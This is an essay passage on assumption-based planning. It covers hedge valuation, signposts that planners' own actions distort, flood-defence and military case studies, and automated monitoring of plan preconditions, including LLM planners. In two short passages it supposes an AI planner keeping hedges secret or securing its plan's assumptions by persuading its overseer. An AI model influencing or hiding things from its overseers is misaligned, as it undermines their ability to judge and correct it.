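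None of the three helps much when a failure comes without warning and a response would be too late. *Adapt or Perish* (2013), a review of these approaches, lists other options: preparing for the worst case, making sure the system recovers quickly, or choosing a plan that does tolerably well in the widest range of futures.

### What a hedge is worth

Planners design a hedge as if the assumption were certain to fail, but when they decide how much to pay for the hedge, they have to allow for the chance that the failure won't happen. They can treat the hedge as a *real option*, which is the right, but not the obligation, to take an action later at a known cost. Kwakkel and colleagues give the example of reserving land that an airport may need for expansion.

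Suppose, with invented numbers, that an airport has a 30 per cent chance of needing a second runway in ten years. For 10 million euros today, a landowner will grant it the right to buy a field for 20 million in year ten. Without that right, somebody will build houses on the field and the airport would have to pay 80 million for it. The value of the hedge is:

value = *p*(*L* − *K*) − *c*

Here *p* is the chance that the airport needs the field, *L* is the cost of getting it without the hedge, *K* is the cost of getting it with the hedge, and *c* is the price of the hedge. The result is 0.3 × (80 − 20) − 10, or 8 million euros, so the airport should buy the right.

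The hedge pays for itself whenever *p* is above *c*/(*L* − *K*), which is 10/60, or about 17 per cent. The calculation is useful even under deep uncertainty, because planners who put the chance at 30 and 60 per cent can still agree to buy the hedge. Interest raises the threshold, because the saving comes ten years after the payment. At 3 per cent a year, 60 million euros in year ten is worth about 45 million today, and the threshold becomes about 22 per cent.

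Planners can also use a break-even chance to reject hedges, and they need a way to do this because they can always find another assumption that might fail. If the airport had only a 5 per cent chance of needing the runway, the same right would cost far more than it was worth.

The right is worth less if a poor signpost leaves the airport unable to tell by year ten whether it needs the runway. Suppose the airport overlooks the need in 40 per cent of the cases where it needs the runway, and buys the field in 10 per cent of the cases where it doesn't. Ignoring interest again, the expected saving falls to 0.3 × 0.6 × 60 − 0.7 × 0.1 × 20, or 9.4 million euros. This is less than the right costs, so the hedge is no longer worth buying.

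Planners can also pay for a response in stages. A new runway can take ten years or more, and Kwakkel and colleagues suggest acquiring the land first, then doing the groundwork, and then building, with a chance to stop after each stage. The money spent on each stage in effect buys the option to go on to the next.

Some hedges make the failure more likely. Dewar and colleagues give the example of meeting a wild animal, where the right shaping action is to stand still and look fierce. Backing away is a hedge that gives a head start if the animal attacks, but it may also provoke the attack. Similarly, if a company opens talks with a second supplier as a hedge, its first supplier might hear of them and leave. Suppose losing the first supplier would cost 50 million euros without the hedge and 20 million with it, but the talks raise the chance of losing it from 10 to 30 per cent. The expected loss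 rises from 5 million to 6 million, so the company would be better off without the hedge even if the talks cost nothing.

Dewar and colleagues suggest preparing such hedges in complete secrecy, or waiting until the shaping actions are clearly failing. A planner that must submit a declaration could keep a hedge secret from the animal or the supplier, but it would still have to disclose it to its overseer.

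### When planners move their own signposts

A good shaping action improves the signpost's reading by making the assumption more secure. But an action can also improve the reading directly and leave the assumption as weak as before.

Kwakkel and colleagues' airport could easily run into this problem, because marketing is one of their shaping actions and passenger demand is one of their signposts. Suppose the airport plans to add a terminal module when it reaches 50 million passengers a year. It cuts its fees to attract airlines, and traffic rises from 47 million to 51 million, which triggers construction. But the case for the module assumed that passengers would come at normal fees. Without the discount, traffic would have fallen to 46 million, so the airport is about to build a module that it may not need.

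The Lake IJssel plan has a similar weakness. Haasnoot and colleagues suggest that the government could subsidise crops that tolerate salt or drought, and could also use farmers' choice of crops as a trigger for changes in water demand. If farmers plant the new crops to collect the subsidy but irrigate as much as before, the signpost will indicate that demand has fallen when it hasn't. The paper doesn't discuss this problem. Planners who look only for signposts that an opponent might fake could miss it, because the farmers aren't trying to deceive anyone.

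The simplest remedy is to watch something that the shaping action doesn't directly affect. The airport could track traffic on routes without a discount, and the Dutch government could measure how much water farmers take from the lake. Planners could also record beforehand how far they expect each shaping action to move each signpost and subtract that amount later, but this is harder because they rarely know how large the effect will be.

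A successful shaping action can mislead planners too. If research keeps the Army's weapons ahead of every countermeasure, the signposts give no warning, and someone looking for savings may cut the research in the belief that the threat has gone.

### Whose preferences?

Before planners can shape an assumption, they have to decide whether they want it to hold. According to Dewar and colleagues, organisations have usually invested so much in their assumptions that they treat any failure as bad and do little to work out the consequences. The Army 21 participants did consider this for each of their worlds, and sometimes found it hard to agree.

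The workshop participants decided that the world in which the United States had stopped being the world's policeman was better than the present one, and they looked for shaping actions to help bring it about. The workshop was set up to draw on military expertise in planning the Army's future, but the participants were also choosing a future for allies who relied on American troops and for citizens who might find soldiers policing their borders and streets.

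Hedging actions usually cause less of this problem, because they mainly change the planners' own organisation. They can still affect outsiders, as when a government stops people from building on land it may want to flood later.

Planning for several sets of values is a partial remedy. Haasnoot and colleagues drew a preferred route across their map for each of three outlooks, one favouring government control, one favouring equality and the environment, and one favouring markets. The routes shared some early steps, so a government could begin with those and put off the argument over values until the routes divided. But the outlooks are stereotypes that the researchers supplied, and a farmer who has to change crops may not share any of them. Planners can also monitor for unintended social and environmental effects, as the 2018 paper proposes, but they would detect a harm only after it had begun.

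Protecting an assumption is most problematic when planners do it by influencing the people who are supposed to control them. Dewar and colleagues treat it as routine for a military service to lobby Congress for the budget its plan assumes. Congress can also hear from the other services and from critics of military spending, but if an AI system tried to secure its plan's assumptions by persuading its overseer, the overseer might have few other sources of advice.

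## What the record of use shows

There is surprisingly little evidence that organisations with signposts, triggers and hedges do better than those without them, as the method's developers admit. A prospective user would want such evidence because all three cost money.

Dewar and colleagues wrote in 1993 that nothing done in the short term could prove that a planning method works. Following one plan for decades wouldn't prove it either, unless somebody ran a competing plan alongside it. They proposed a more general test of whether planners find the method useful, and judged it a success on that basis. The Army's doctrine and personnel planners were already using it, and its equipment and intelligence planners were studying it. By 2002, Dewar's list of users also included the other US services, at least two foreign militaries, a Fortune 100 company, a small speciality shop, a large water district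 and several users in higher education.

Adoption is weak evidence that a method works. Planners may take up a method because a superior likes it or because it makes a plan look careful. The intelligence agencies' structured techniques showed that a method can spread widely without anyone checking whether it works. A list of users also leaves out how many gave up the method. Much of the work on Dewar's list was proprietary, so outsiders can't check it.

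Dewar accepts that the surprises a method has prevented are hard to count. He offers indirect evidence, including the manufacturer whose plans relied on the economic boom continuing. When the market turned, he writes, the company was not entirely prepared but not entirely surprised either. This is a modest claim, and more so because his team raised the assumption in late 2000, when it was too late for the company to prepare a response. The Nasdaq index of mostly technology shares had peaked that March and lost about half its value by the end of the year.

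His other example is the Army's reliance on superior long-range weapons. After RAND identified this assumption, the Army changed its draft doctrine to stress the importance of keeping that lead. The United States did keep it, and might well have done so anyway. In the first example, the assumption failed but the plan had hardly changed. Better evidence than either example would be a case in which an assumption failed and the organisation came through well because it had prepared.

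### What a controlled test would need

A proper test would need many organisations with finished plans. Researchers would randomly assign half of them to assumption-based planning and give the other half an ordinary review of the same length, since any extra attention might improve a plan. All planners would record their expectations at the start. Judges who didn't know which group a plan belonged to would later decide which failures had been surprises, and which of those were avoidable.

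Suppose, with invented numbers, that 40 per cent of ordinary plans suffer an avoidable surprise and assumption-based planning reduces this to 25 per cent. Researchers would need about 150 plans in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level. The trial would be expensive but possible with two-year projects, such as product launches, while a trial of thirty-year plans would also take thirty years.

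No trial of this kind seems to have been published for the whole method. The premortem experiments tested one way of finding weaknesses, and the Schiphol studies tested adaptive plans in simulations, which don't test whether people remember to check the signposts. Most of the remaining evidence comes from individual plans that people have monitored for years.

### Fourteen years on the Thames

Thames Estuary 2100, a pathways plan for protecting London and the estuary from the tide, is probably the best documented of these. The Environment Agency, which is responsible for managing flood risk in England, published it in 2012. The plan relies heavily on the Thames Barrier, a row of steel gates in east London in service since the early 1980s. The Agency set dates for raising the river walls and replacing the Barrier, and expected to move those dates as conditions changed.

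The first five-year review, the Environment Agency's *Thames Estuary 2100* (2016), covered ten indicators. The Agency uses the first, sea level, to judge when it will have to raise defences or build a new barrier. According to its *Taking an adaptive approach*, the Agency also checks the number of people and buildings at risk, the condition of the defences and the state of wildlife habitat every five years. It follows new climate projections, and it revises the whole plan every ten years.

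The first full revision came out in 2023. The Environment Agency's *Major updates to Thames Estuary 2100 from 2012 to 2023* and *Tackling tidal flood risk* (2023) give the old and new dates.

| Milestone | Date in the 2012 plan | Date after the review |
|---|---|---|
| Raise defences downstream of the Barrier | 2040 | 2040 |
| Raise defences upstream of the Barrier | 2065 | 2050 |
| Decide what will replace the Barrier | 2050 | 2040 |
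| Replace the Barrier | 2070 | 2070 |

The upstream date shows why planners may need more than one signpost. Sea level was rising about as fast as the plan had assumed, so on that evidence the Agency could have left the dates alone. But the Barrier was closing more often, and *Tackling tidal flood risk* gives this as a reason to raise the upstream walls sooner. If operators close the gates too many times in a year, they run short of time for maintenance. With higher walls upstream, they can leave the gates open on more of the lesser tides.

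It is harder to say how much of the change came from monitoring. In its press release, the Environment Agency attributed the earlier dates to accelerating sea-level rise and better climate models. The University of Southampton's *Thames Estuary report highlights changes over the last decade* (2021) also describes a rapid acceleration. This could fit with a rise "as expected" if the original plan had allowed for some acceleration. But scientists would have improved the climate models even if no one had counted Barrier closures, and an agency without signposts that reopened its plan every ten years might also have moved the dates.

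The Insurer's *River Thames shows "clear influences of climate change"* gives a sea-level rise of 2.68 mm a year at Tilbury from 1911 to 2018 and 4.26 mm a year at Silvertown from 1990 to 2018. These figures can't establish by themselves that the rise is accelerating, because they come from different places as well as different periods.

In August 2026, the Environment Agency added a summary of its fifteen-year monitoring review to its *Thames Estuary 2100 (TE2100)* (2023) page. Later that month, RIA Novosti's *Новую плотину через Темзу придется построить на 20 лет раньше, пишут СМИ* (2026) relayed a Financial Times report that the Thames Barrier might need replacing between 2050 and 2060. Unnamed officials told the newspaper that heavy use had worn the Barrier faster than expected and hindered repairs. Operators had closed it more than 220 times, including 50 times in 2013–14, and expected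 to close it 50 times a year by 2035. The claim about earlier replacement is second-hand, and in July the Agency's own guidance still gave 2070 as the replacement date.

If the officials are right, the assumption at risk is the one about the Barrier's working life. The original plan allowed 20 years between choosing a replacement and having it in place. If the work takes that long, a replacement chosen in 2040 would be ready just in time if it is needed by 2060, but ten years late if it is needed by 2050.

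The number of closures can also mislead, depending on the assumption being checked. Of the 50 closures in 2013–14, 41 were mainly a response to high river flow after heavy rain. An engineer checking for wear should count all 50, but someone using closures to track changes in the sea should exclude most of them.

The Thames plan shows that a public body can keep monitoring for more than a decade and change its planned dates as a result. It is much weaker evidence that the body will act on time, because the expensive work is still to come. According to the Environment Agency's *Thames Estuary Asset Management Team 2100 programme*, the work until 2035 is mostly maintenance, monitoring and safeguarding land for future defences. Safeguarding the land is a sensible hedging action and far cheaper than raising the flood walls in inner London.

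### The Dutch get an early warning

In the Netherlands, the Delta Programme assigned monitoring to a Signal Group of ten experts on climate, water, society and the economy. The group had to map outside developments and warn when the plan might need to change. Its first results, in 2017, included early warnings that sea-level rise might accelerate and that heavy rainfall was increasing.

As of 2018, according to Haasnoot and colleagues, signals such as the sea-level warning had neither sped up nor changed the plan's implementation. The Dutch government responded to the warning by starting a larger research programme on sea-level rise in 2019. In its first six-yearly review, in 2020, the Delta Programme kept its main strategies with limited changes and scheduled the next review for 2026.

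More research is a reasonable response to a weak signal, and the Signal Group's own approach recommends it. But officials also commission research to put off difficult decisions, and further study without action can use up the lead time the warning was meant to provide. One way to tell the difference is to check whether officials have stated a date or reading at which the research must end in a decision.

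Some people involved in the Delta Programme doubted that it needed a separate warning system, since it already used scenarios and updated its plans every six years. The same question applies to any monitoring scheme. If a warning is equally likely to appear at any time between two such reviews, an organisation that waits for the next review loses three years on average and six at most. A three-year delay matters a great deal for an action that takes five years, but less for one that takes thirty.

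### A shortage in Southern California

RAND's simulations identified conditions for the Metropolitan Water District to watch, but they don't show that watching those conditions improved the district's decisions.

In April 2022, during a severe drought, the district imposed emergency restrictions on areas with about six million people, many of whom could water their gardens only one day a week. This was its most serious recent shortage, and it arose partly from a lack of pipes and pumps. The affected areas depended on supplies from Northern California, and the district could not bring them enough of the water it had stored elsewhere. A signpost for total regional supply can look acceptable in such a year while one part of the region runs short.

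That August, after a shortage, the district's board committed to making supplies equally reliable for all its member agencies. In 2023 it began work on a climate adaptation master plan, under which it uses signposts to decide when to invest in new projects. There has been little time to test the signposts.

### Who watches and who has to act

The Environment Agency does most of the monitoring on the Thames but owns few of the flood defences. When the ten-year review came out, Baroness Brown, who chaired its advisory group, pointed out that the Agency was responsible for only 12 per cent of the estuary's more than 3,000 defences. The Agency's *What needs to be done across the estuary* leaves maintenance to the owners, while the Agency works with them and the councils to plan upgrades. Even when monitoring correctly shows that work is needed, hundreds of owners may still have to find the money.

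Hermans, Haasnoot and colleagues (2017), in *Designing monitoring arrangements for collaborative learning about adaptation pathways*, studied this problem at Lake IJssel. They interviewed six people from the national water authority, the Delta Programme, two regional water authorities, a nature organisation and a farming organisation, and later discussed the results with officials in two workshops. The interviewees easily produced a long list of critical assumptions, but turning those about outside conditions into signposts with trigger values proved nearly impossible.

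Many of the suggested triggers were vague. One was that the lake's supply "frequently" falls short of what the region requires, which leaves open how often that is and who decides what the region requires. Most of the precise values were ones that politicians had already agreed, such as a 20 cm reserve of water in the lake, or that interest groups favoured. The nature organisation wanted no decline in species at all, and added that once anyone notices a decline, it is already too late. Nobody specified what readings to expect before a trigger was reached, so nobody could tell whether a decision was approaching.

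Hermans and colleagues explain this by separating technical signposts from political ones. Scientists can work out what river flow would make a pumping station inadequate. How much crop damage farmers should tolerate is a political question, and officials may prefer not to answer it because a precise number would limit their later choices. The distant deadlines made this worse, since few people felt any urgency.

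National officials also often depend on local staff for the information they need to make decisions. Local staff bear much of the burden of collecting it and may get little in return. Hermans and colleagues suggest arranging the work so that those who supply the information also benefit, because otherwise they have little reason to keep doing it well.

Staff who carry out a plan can also change it without telling anyone. In one case that Hermans and colleagues cite, a water company required central approval to replace equipment above a certain price. Its engineers ordered the parts separately to stay below the limit. This made repairs faster and the water supply more reliable, but it cost more and defeated the purpose of the rule. A manager who watched only the large orders would have thought the policy was working.

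Monitoring over decades can fail if managers keep changing the indicators, because the people who collect the data become tired and cynical. It can also fail if the indicators never change. Filing the report may then become an end in itself, and the figures may eventually become unreliable. An organisation can produce a report every year for decades after its staff have forgotten which decision it was for.

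Suppose a plan is checked every five years for thirty years, and each time there is a 90 per cent chance that the outgoing staff explain to their successors what the signpost is for. The chance that the explanation survives all six handovers is 0.9⁶, or about 53 per cent. In *Keeping track of adaptation in the Dutch delta* (2016), the Dutch environmental assessment agency (PBL) addresses part of this problem. It advises the Delta Programme to settle clearly who does what and when, and to have a way to revise goals when the evidence calls for it.

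### Israel in October 1973

Clear responsibilities may not help if the responsible people explain the warning away. In 1973, Israeli military intelligence assumed that Egypt would not attack until it had aircraft or missiles that could strike deep inside Israel, and that Syria would not attack without Egypt. The assumption was so familiar that it had a name, "the Concept". Egypt and Syria attacked together on 6 October.

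An official inquiry, the Agranat Commission, criticised military intelligence for clinging to the Concept. It also criticised a second assumption, that intelligence would always give enough notice to call up the reserves. This was one of the army's most load-bearing assumptions because its defence plans relied on that promise, but the commission found no good grounds for the promise.

The Israelis had listed the assumption and mostly monitored it, but they misinterpreted what they saw. They saw Egyptian and Syrian forces massing, and shortly before the attack they learned that the families of Soviet advisers were leaving both countries. In the first days of October a junior intelligence officer, Benjamin Siman-Tov, argued that Egypt's announced military exercise might be cover for an attack, but his reports didn't reach the senior leadership. Analysts accepted that it was an exercise and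 attributed Syria's build-up largely to fear of Israel.

The Concept also led analysts to watch the wrong signpost. Watching for long-range weapons made sense while Egypt was waiting for them, but by late 1972 President Anwar Sadat had decided to fight a limited war without waiting. In Raso and colleagues' terms, the signpost was still easy to observe but had lost most of its relevance.

An earlier false alarm probably made matters worse. That spring, the chief of staff took costly precautions against a possible attack, although the head of military intelligence, Eli Zeira, thought war unlikely. No war came, so Zeira's judgement looked better in October, when he again thought war unlikely.

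But mobilising can be the right choice even when war is unlikely. Suppose a surprise attack would do 20 times as much harm as a needless mobilisation, and mobilising in time would prevent that harm. The government should then mobilise whenever the chance of war is above 5 per cent, and an analyst could easily call a 10 per cent chance unlikely. A trigger agreed in advance and tied to troop positions would have made the decision depend less on what one man thought Egypt intended. As it was, a convincing warning from a spy reached Israel about ten hours before the attack, but the army needed at least a day or two to mobilise its reserves fully.

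### Iraq in 2003

American planners also wrote down assumptions before they invaded Iraq. In declassified briefing slides from August 2002, US Central Command assumed that the State Department would promote a "broad-based, credible provisional government" before the invasion. It also projected that only about 5,000 American troops would be left in Iraq by December 2006, but the actual number was well over 100,000.

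No such government existed when the invasion began in March 2003. The plan had changed since the previous August, and the Pentagon had taken charge of preparing for the aftermath. Still, the signpost was unusually clear, with a yes-or-no answer and a known date. The case also shows the danger of relying on another department to make an assumption true.

In *After Saddam* (2008), Nora Bensahel, Olga Oliker and colleagues at RAND examined planning for the period after the invasion of Iraq. Officials had expected the fighting to end decisively and leave the country secure. They had also expected Iraqis to welcome the troops, ministries to keep running, and Iraqi police and soldiers to maintain order. Officials did little to prepare in case they were wrong.

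People challenged those expectations before the war began. In February 2003, General Eric Shinseki, the Army's chief of staff, told a Senate committee that the occupation might require several hundred thousand soldiers. Two days later, Paul Wolfowitz, the deputy defence secretary, called such estimates far too high and said it was hard to imagine that keeping order after the war would take more troops than winning it.

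The failure here was in acting, particularly in hedging. When looters stripped the ministries in Baghdad that April, everyone could see that order had broken down, but the Americans had too few troops and police ready to restore it. In May, the occupation authority formally dissolved the Iraqi army. Most of its soldiers had already gone home, but the order ended any early prospect of recalling them to keep the peace.

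Historians study both cases because they ended badly. Few people write books about warnings that leaders ignored without harm, so cases like these can't show how often ignoring a warning is a mistake.

### Is the institution to blame?

Defenders of assumption-based planning can reply that the institution is to blame for a missed signpost. Neither Israel in 1973 nor the United States in 2003 was applying RAND's full method, and no method can make a general believe a report. The reply is fair to the extent that these cases did not test the full method. Step 5, done seriously, also seems likely to have helped in Iraq, because it would have required planners to describe the country without working ministries or police and decide what they needed to prepare.

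The Israeli case fits this defence less well. If military intelligence had applied the method in 1973, believers in the Concept would have chosen the signposts. They would probably have picked long-range weapons, which they were already watching. An outsider might have objected, but Siman-Tov did object and it made no difference.

Changing the institution doesn't reliably prevent surprise. After the 1973 war, Israeli military intelligence set up a unit to argue against its prevailing assessments. The unit still existed on 7 October 2023, when Hamas took Israel by surprise.

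The defence also has to treat successes and failures in the same way. If the institution takes all the blame for a missed warning, it should also get all the credit for a useful one. The Environment Agency would then get all the credit for revising its dates, and nothing that happened to any plan could be evidence about the method.

Some patients in a drug trial stop taking the drug, and medical researchers normally still count them in the group that was assigned it. This measures the effect of prescribing the drug to real people, who don't always take it. A trial of assumption-based planning should likewise include the organisations that adopt it and later stop looking at their signposts.

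Suppose the method halves avoidable surprises for organisations that keep monitoring their signposts and does nothing for those that stop. If 40 per cent are still monitoring after ten years, the average reduction at that point is 20 per cent. The lower figure is the better estimate for an organisation deciding whether to adopt the method, unless it has good reason to think it will keep monitoring.

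## How automated planners monitor the conditions of their own plans

Users of RAND's method find a plan's assumptions by reading documents and questioning people, and then have to remember to check them. If the plan is written in a formal language, a program can do both. It can compute all the conditions that the remaining steps need and check them before each step, so nobody has to list the assumptions by hand.

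### Working backwards from the goal

In the earlier example, a taxi has to carry Fred from downtown to the park. The model below lists each action's preconditions, the facts it makes true and the facts it makes false. It adds one condition to the example, that the road to the park is open.

| Action | Preconditions | Adds | Deletes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Load Fred | Taxi downtown, Fred downtown | Fred in taxi | Fred downtown |
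| Drive | Taxi downtown, road open | Taxi at park | Taxi downtown |
| Unload Fred | Taxi at park, Fred in taxi | Fred at park | Fred in taxi |

Pellier and Fiorino's check worked forwards from a full description of the world. *Regression* works backwards from the goal. Suppose a set of conditions *G* has to hold after action *a*. As long as *a* deletes nothing in *G*, the state before it must satisfy:

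R(*G*, *a*) = (*G* − Add*ₐ*) ∪ Pre*ₐ*

The conditions that must hold before *a* are those that must hold afterwards (*G*), minus any that *a* brings about, plus *a*'s preconditions. If *a* deletes something in *G*, no state before *a* can lead to *G*, and the plan cannot work as it stands. *Monitoring the Execution of Partial-Order Plans via Regression* (Muise, McIlraith and Beck, 2011) gives nearly the same rule, but the printed version also requires *G* to contain everything that *a* adds, which would rule out any action with a harmless side effect.

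The goal of the taxi plan is {Fred at park}. Working back from there gives the condition to check before each step:

- **Before unloading:** ({Fred at park} − {Fred at park}) ∪ {taxi at park, Fred in taxi} = {taxi at park, Fred in taxi}
- **Before driving:** ({taxi at park, Fred in taxi} − {taxi at park}) ∪ {taxi downtown, road open} = {Fred in taxi, taxi downtown, road open}
- **Before loading:** ({Fred in taxi, taxi downtown, road open} − {Fred in taxi}) ∪ {taxi downtown, Fred downtown} = {taxi downtown, Fred downtown, road open}

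The list of conditions to check before loading Fred includes the open road, although loading him doesn't require it. If the road were closed, a driver who checked only the next action's preconditions would find out after loading Fred. The list also leaves out everything irrelevant, such as where the other taxis are. Within this model, the rest of the plan succeeds if and only if every listed condition holds. Computing the lists takes a single pass through the plan, however long it took to find the plan.

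Regression also shows when a plan could never work. If the goal required the taxi to finish downtown too, "taxi downtown" would have to be true after driving. Driving deletes that condition, so the calculation stops.

### Triangle tables

A robot at the Stanford Research Institute was using lists of this kind by the early 1970s. One program, STRIPS, wrote its plans, and another, PLANEX, carried them out. Fikes (1971), in *Monitored Execution of Robot Plans Produced by STRIPS*, described the first version of PLANEX. A year later, Fikes, Hart and Nilsson (1972), in *Learning and Executing Generalized Robot Plans*, explained how it stored a plan as a *triangle table*, which records where each needed fact comes from. For the taxi plan, and leaving out facts that no step needs, the table looks like this:

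| Needed for | True at the start | Added by loading | Added by driving | Added by unloading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loading | Taxi downtown, Fred downtown | | | |
| Driving | Taxi downtown, road open | | | |
| Unloading | | Fred in taxi | Taxi at park | |
| Goal | | | | Fred at park |

The conditions that must hold before driving are those in the driving row and every row below it, in the columns to the left of "Added by driving". Fikes and colleagues call this rectangle a *kernel*. It contains "taxi downtown", "road open" and "Fred in taxi", the same list that regression gives.

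After each action, PLANEX starts at the goal and works back through the kernels until it finds one that is true. If that kernel is the goal, PLANEX stops; otherwise it carries out that kernel's step. When running a taxi that takes Fred to the park, PLANEX would stop if Fred had already got there on his own. If he got out before the taxi left, PLANEX would have him board again. If the taxi broke down halfway, no kernel would be true, and STRIPS would have to make a new plan.

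PLANEX can also accept substitutes, because it works from a generalised version of the plan. Fikes and colleagues imagine a robot that is pushing a box to a window so that it can climb up and close it, and finds another box already there. The robot carries on with the plan, which requires only that some box be under the window. However, PLANEX looks up facts in the robot's stored description of the world, so a bad sensor reading can make a false condition look true.

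Later researchers relaxed the fixed order of steps. If a plan specifies only which steps must come before others, it allows many sequences, and it can continue as long as one of them still works. Muise and colleagues compute the conditions for all the sequences together and compile them into a diagram that gives the next action for any state. On standard test problems, this was 2 to 17 times as fast as monitoring a single sequence and up to 2.5 times as robust.

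Some conditions also have to hold between the checks. For example, Fred should stay in the taxi until it reaches the park. In *A Temporal Logic-Based Planning and Execution Monitoring System*, Kvarnström, Heintz and Doherty (2008) write such requirements as formulas about how facts change over time, and a monitor evaluates them while the plan runs.

Acting on a failed condition straight away isn't always sensible. *Approximately Optimal Monitoring of Plan Preconditions* gives the example of a traffic jam on a stretch of road that the driver won't reach for several hours. The jam makes the plan unworkable now, but it may well clear before the driver gets there. Checking also uses resources, and a program that checks every future precondition at every step may use more than the early warnings justify.

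### Watching the reasons for a choice

A plan can still work after the reason for choosing it no longer holds. In *Rationale-Based Monitoring for Planning in Dynamic Environments*, Veloso, Pollack and Cox (1998) had a planning program called Prodigy record the facts behind each of its decisions and monitor them while it was still planning. Suppose Washington is the preferred place to land a helicopter, but Prodigy chooses Pittsburgh because Washington has fog. Fog in Pittsburgh would break the plan, while clear skies in Washington would leave it workable but remove the reason for choosing it, so Prodigy monitors the weather in both cities.

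RAND's negation test would not identify the fog in Washington as something to monitor, because the Pittsburgh plan works whether or not the fog lifts. But someone deciding later whether to stay with the plan would want to know if the fog had lifted.

Prodigy also monitors for new members of a group. If a military plan involves destroying every bridge over a river and somebody discovers another bridge, the program adds the goal of destroying it. Depending on what has changed, it can add steps to the plan, remove steps no longer needed, or switch to an alternative it had rejected.

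The experiments were preliminary. In an artificial problem where a shorter plan became available during planning, Prodigy finished sooner with the monitors than without them, though it saved less time when the change came later. In another test, a fact that the plan needed became false and could not be restored. Without monitors, Prodigy produced a plan that could not work. Veloso and colleagues had not yet worked out how Prodigy should decide whether to respond to a change, and a program that responded to every change might never finish planning.

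When the world differed from what a program had predicted, the program usually dropped its plan and started again, which was often unnecessary. *Monitoring Plan Optimality During Execution* (Fritz and McIlraith, 2007) extends the methods for checking that a plan still works so that they also check whether it is still the best one. Suppose a taxi is taking Fred to the park by the main road, which takes 20 minutes, and the ring road takes 30. If a jam adds five minutes to the main road, the taxi should stay on it. If the jam adds 15, the plan's preconditions all still hold and it will still get Fred to the park, but the ring road is now quicker.

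### When the world stops matching the model

These monitors assume that the model is right about what each action does. ModelPlex, which Stefan Mitsch and André Platzer developed for computer-controlled machines such as cars and aircraft, also tests that assumption. Engineers can prove mathematically that a controller will never let a car hit an obstacle, but the proof is about a model of the car. ModelPlex turns the model into a monitor that compares each set of sensor readings with the previous one. If the model doesn't allow the change between them, the proof no longer covers the car, and the system switches to a fail-safe action such as braking. ModelPlex can also check the controller's commands before the car carries them out.

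In an invented example, a car is travelling at 20 metres per second, 50 metres from a wall. The proof assumes that the brakes slow the car by at least 5 metres per second every second, so it will stop within 20²/(2 × 5) = 40 metres. On an icy road, the brakes slow it by only 3 metres per second every second. After a tenth of a second of braking, the car has slowed by 0.3 metres per second, but the model requires at least 0.5, so the monitor reports a mismatch. By then the car needs another 65 metres to stop but is 48 metres from the wall.

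The monitor detected the broken assumption almost at once, but still too late. ModelPlex can therefore also calculate in advance whether a deviation of limited size could make the system unsafe before the next check.

### Language models as planners

When a language model writes a plan without a formal model of the task, a program has nothing from which to compute the plan's conditions. In *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics*, Miro-Lopez-Feliu, Miró López-Feliu and colleagues (2026) gave language models tasks in ordinary English but kept a hidden formal model of each task, so that a program could check every action. The 50 tasks ranged from stacking blocks to moving hospital patients between wards, and ten were impossible. In one set of trials, the models wrote a complete plan in advance. In another, they acted one step at a time and could inspect the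 current state at any time, but a single action with a false precondition ended the attempt.

The best result fell from 78 per cent of the solvable tasks when agents planned in advance to 40 per cent when they acted step by step. Acting step by step should be no harder, because an agent can still write the whole plan first and then carry it out. Step-by-step attempts averaged 5.8 actions and only 0.5 inspections of the state, although the instructions advised agents to inspect it when unsure. Violated preconditions ended 84 per cent of the failed attempts at solvable tasks.

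The lack of inspection can't fully explain the drop, since models that planned in advance could not inspect anything either and still did better. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues suspect that the agents committed themselves to actions before they had a complete plan. But inspecting the state would have exposed most of the false preconditions in time. The team also added a critic, a second call to the same model that reviewed each proposed action. Violations ended 66 per cent of the attempts with the critic and 67 per cent without it. The critic read the same history as the agent and could not inspect the state either.

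The models were even worse at recognising impossible tasks, succeeding in 32 of 360 attempts. The four models tested, two versions of GPT-4o and two of Gemini 2.0, were old by October 2026, and the team deliberately left out models trained to reason at length. Current models may do much better. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues conclude that the decision to check shouldn't be left to the model, and that a separate program should intercept bad actions. They leave open whether the agents would then recover.

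*GAVEL* (Wang, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that checks a language model's plan for a household robot before the robot does anything. The system stores the robot's world as a graph of rooms, objects and the relations between them, with preconditions and effects for nine basic actions, and runs the plan through this graph. If a violated precondition makes the fix clear, GAVEL edits the plan. For example, when the robot is too far away to grasp a cup, GAVEL inserts a step to go to the cup. It sends other errors back to the language model, which gets a limited number of planning attempts.

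The tests covered 100 long single tasks and 500 instructions that each combined two to five tasks. Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B are small models that can run on local hardware.

| Test | Language model | Success without checking | Success with GAVEL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 single tasks | Qwen3-4B | 21.8% | 88.8% |
| 100 single tasks | Qwen3-8B | 41.2% | 91.8% |
| 500 combined instructions | Qwen3-8B | 19.9% | 92.6% |
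| 100 of the combined instructions | GPT-5.6 Sol | 24.6% | 99.2% |
| 100 of the combined instructions | Claude Sonnet 5 | 38.6% | 99.4% |

The last two rows matter most because they show that much stronger models still made errors that a simple check could catch. On those 100 instructions, GPT-5.6 Sol without checking scored barely higher than Qwen3-8B, at 23.6 per cent. Reporting the errors helped less than also repairing them. On the single tasks, Qwen3-8B reached 76.4 per cent when it only received error reports, and 76.2 per cent when GAVEL only made repairs.

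These figures come from a test that favored the checker, though, because the simulator that scored the plans followed the same sort of rules as the graph, giving GAVEL a nearly perfect model of its world. A more detailed simulator gave the same results on all the single tasks, but Wang and colleagues did not test whether a real arm could reach the cup. Of the 38 failures that remained on the combined instructions, 21 came from misidentifying the objects in the instruction and only five from plans that could not run. GAVEL can check a plan against the graph but has no comparable way to check that the graph captures what the person asked for.

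### Guesses that look like facts

A robot often has to plan before it has found everything it needs. GAVEL estimates which room an unseen object is in. On held-out test queries, the room it ranked most likely was correct 47 per cent of the time, but a version that planned for that room alone still completed 92.6 per cent of the combined instructions, the same share as the full system. The wrong guesses only made the robot travel further. Planning for all the possible rooms and reordering the tasks as the robot looked around shortened the average journey from 82.5 to 78.0 metres.

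In *Planning Commitment of LLM under Partial Observability*, Huang, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested how much language models should rely on guesses when planning. In one set of problems, a model had to reach a coin in a nine-room building without knowing how the rooms connected. In another, it had to move an object between rooms of a house. "Conservative" versions planned only from what they had observed, while "aggressive" ones filled in the missing facts and planned all the way to the goal. Some versions wrote the plan directly, and others wrote a formal description of the world from which a conventional planning program computed the plan.

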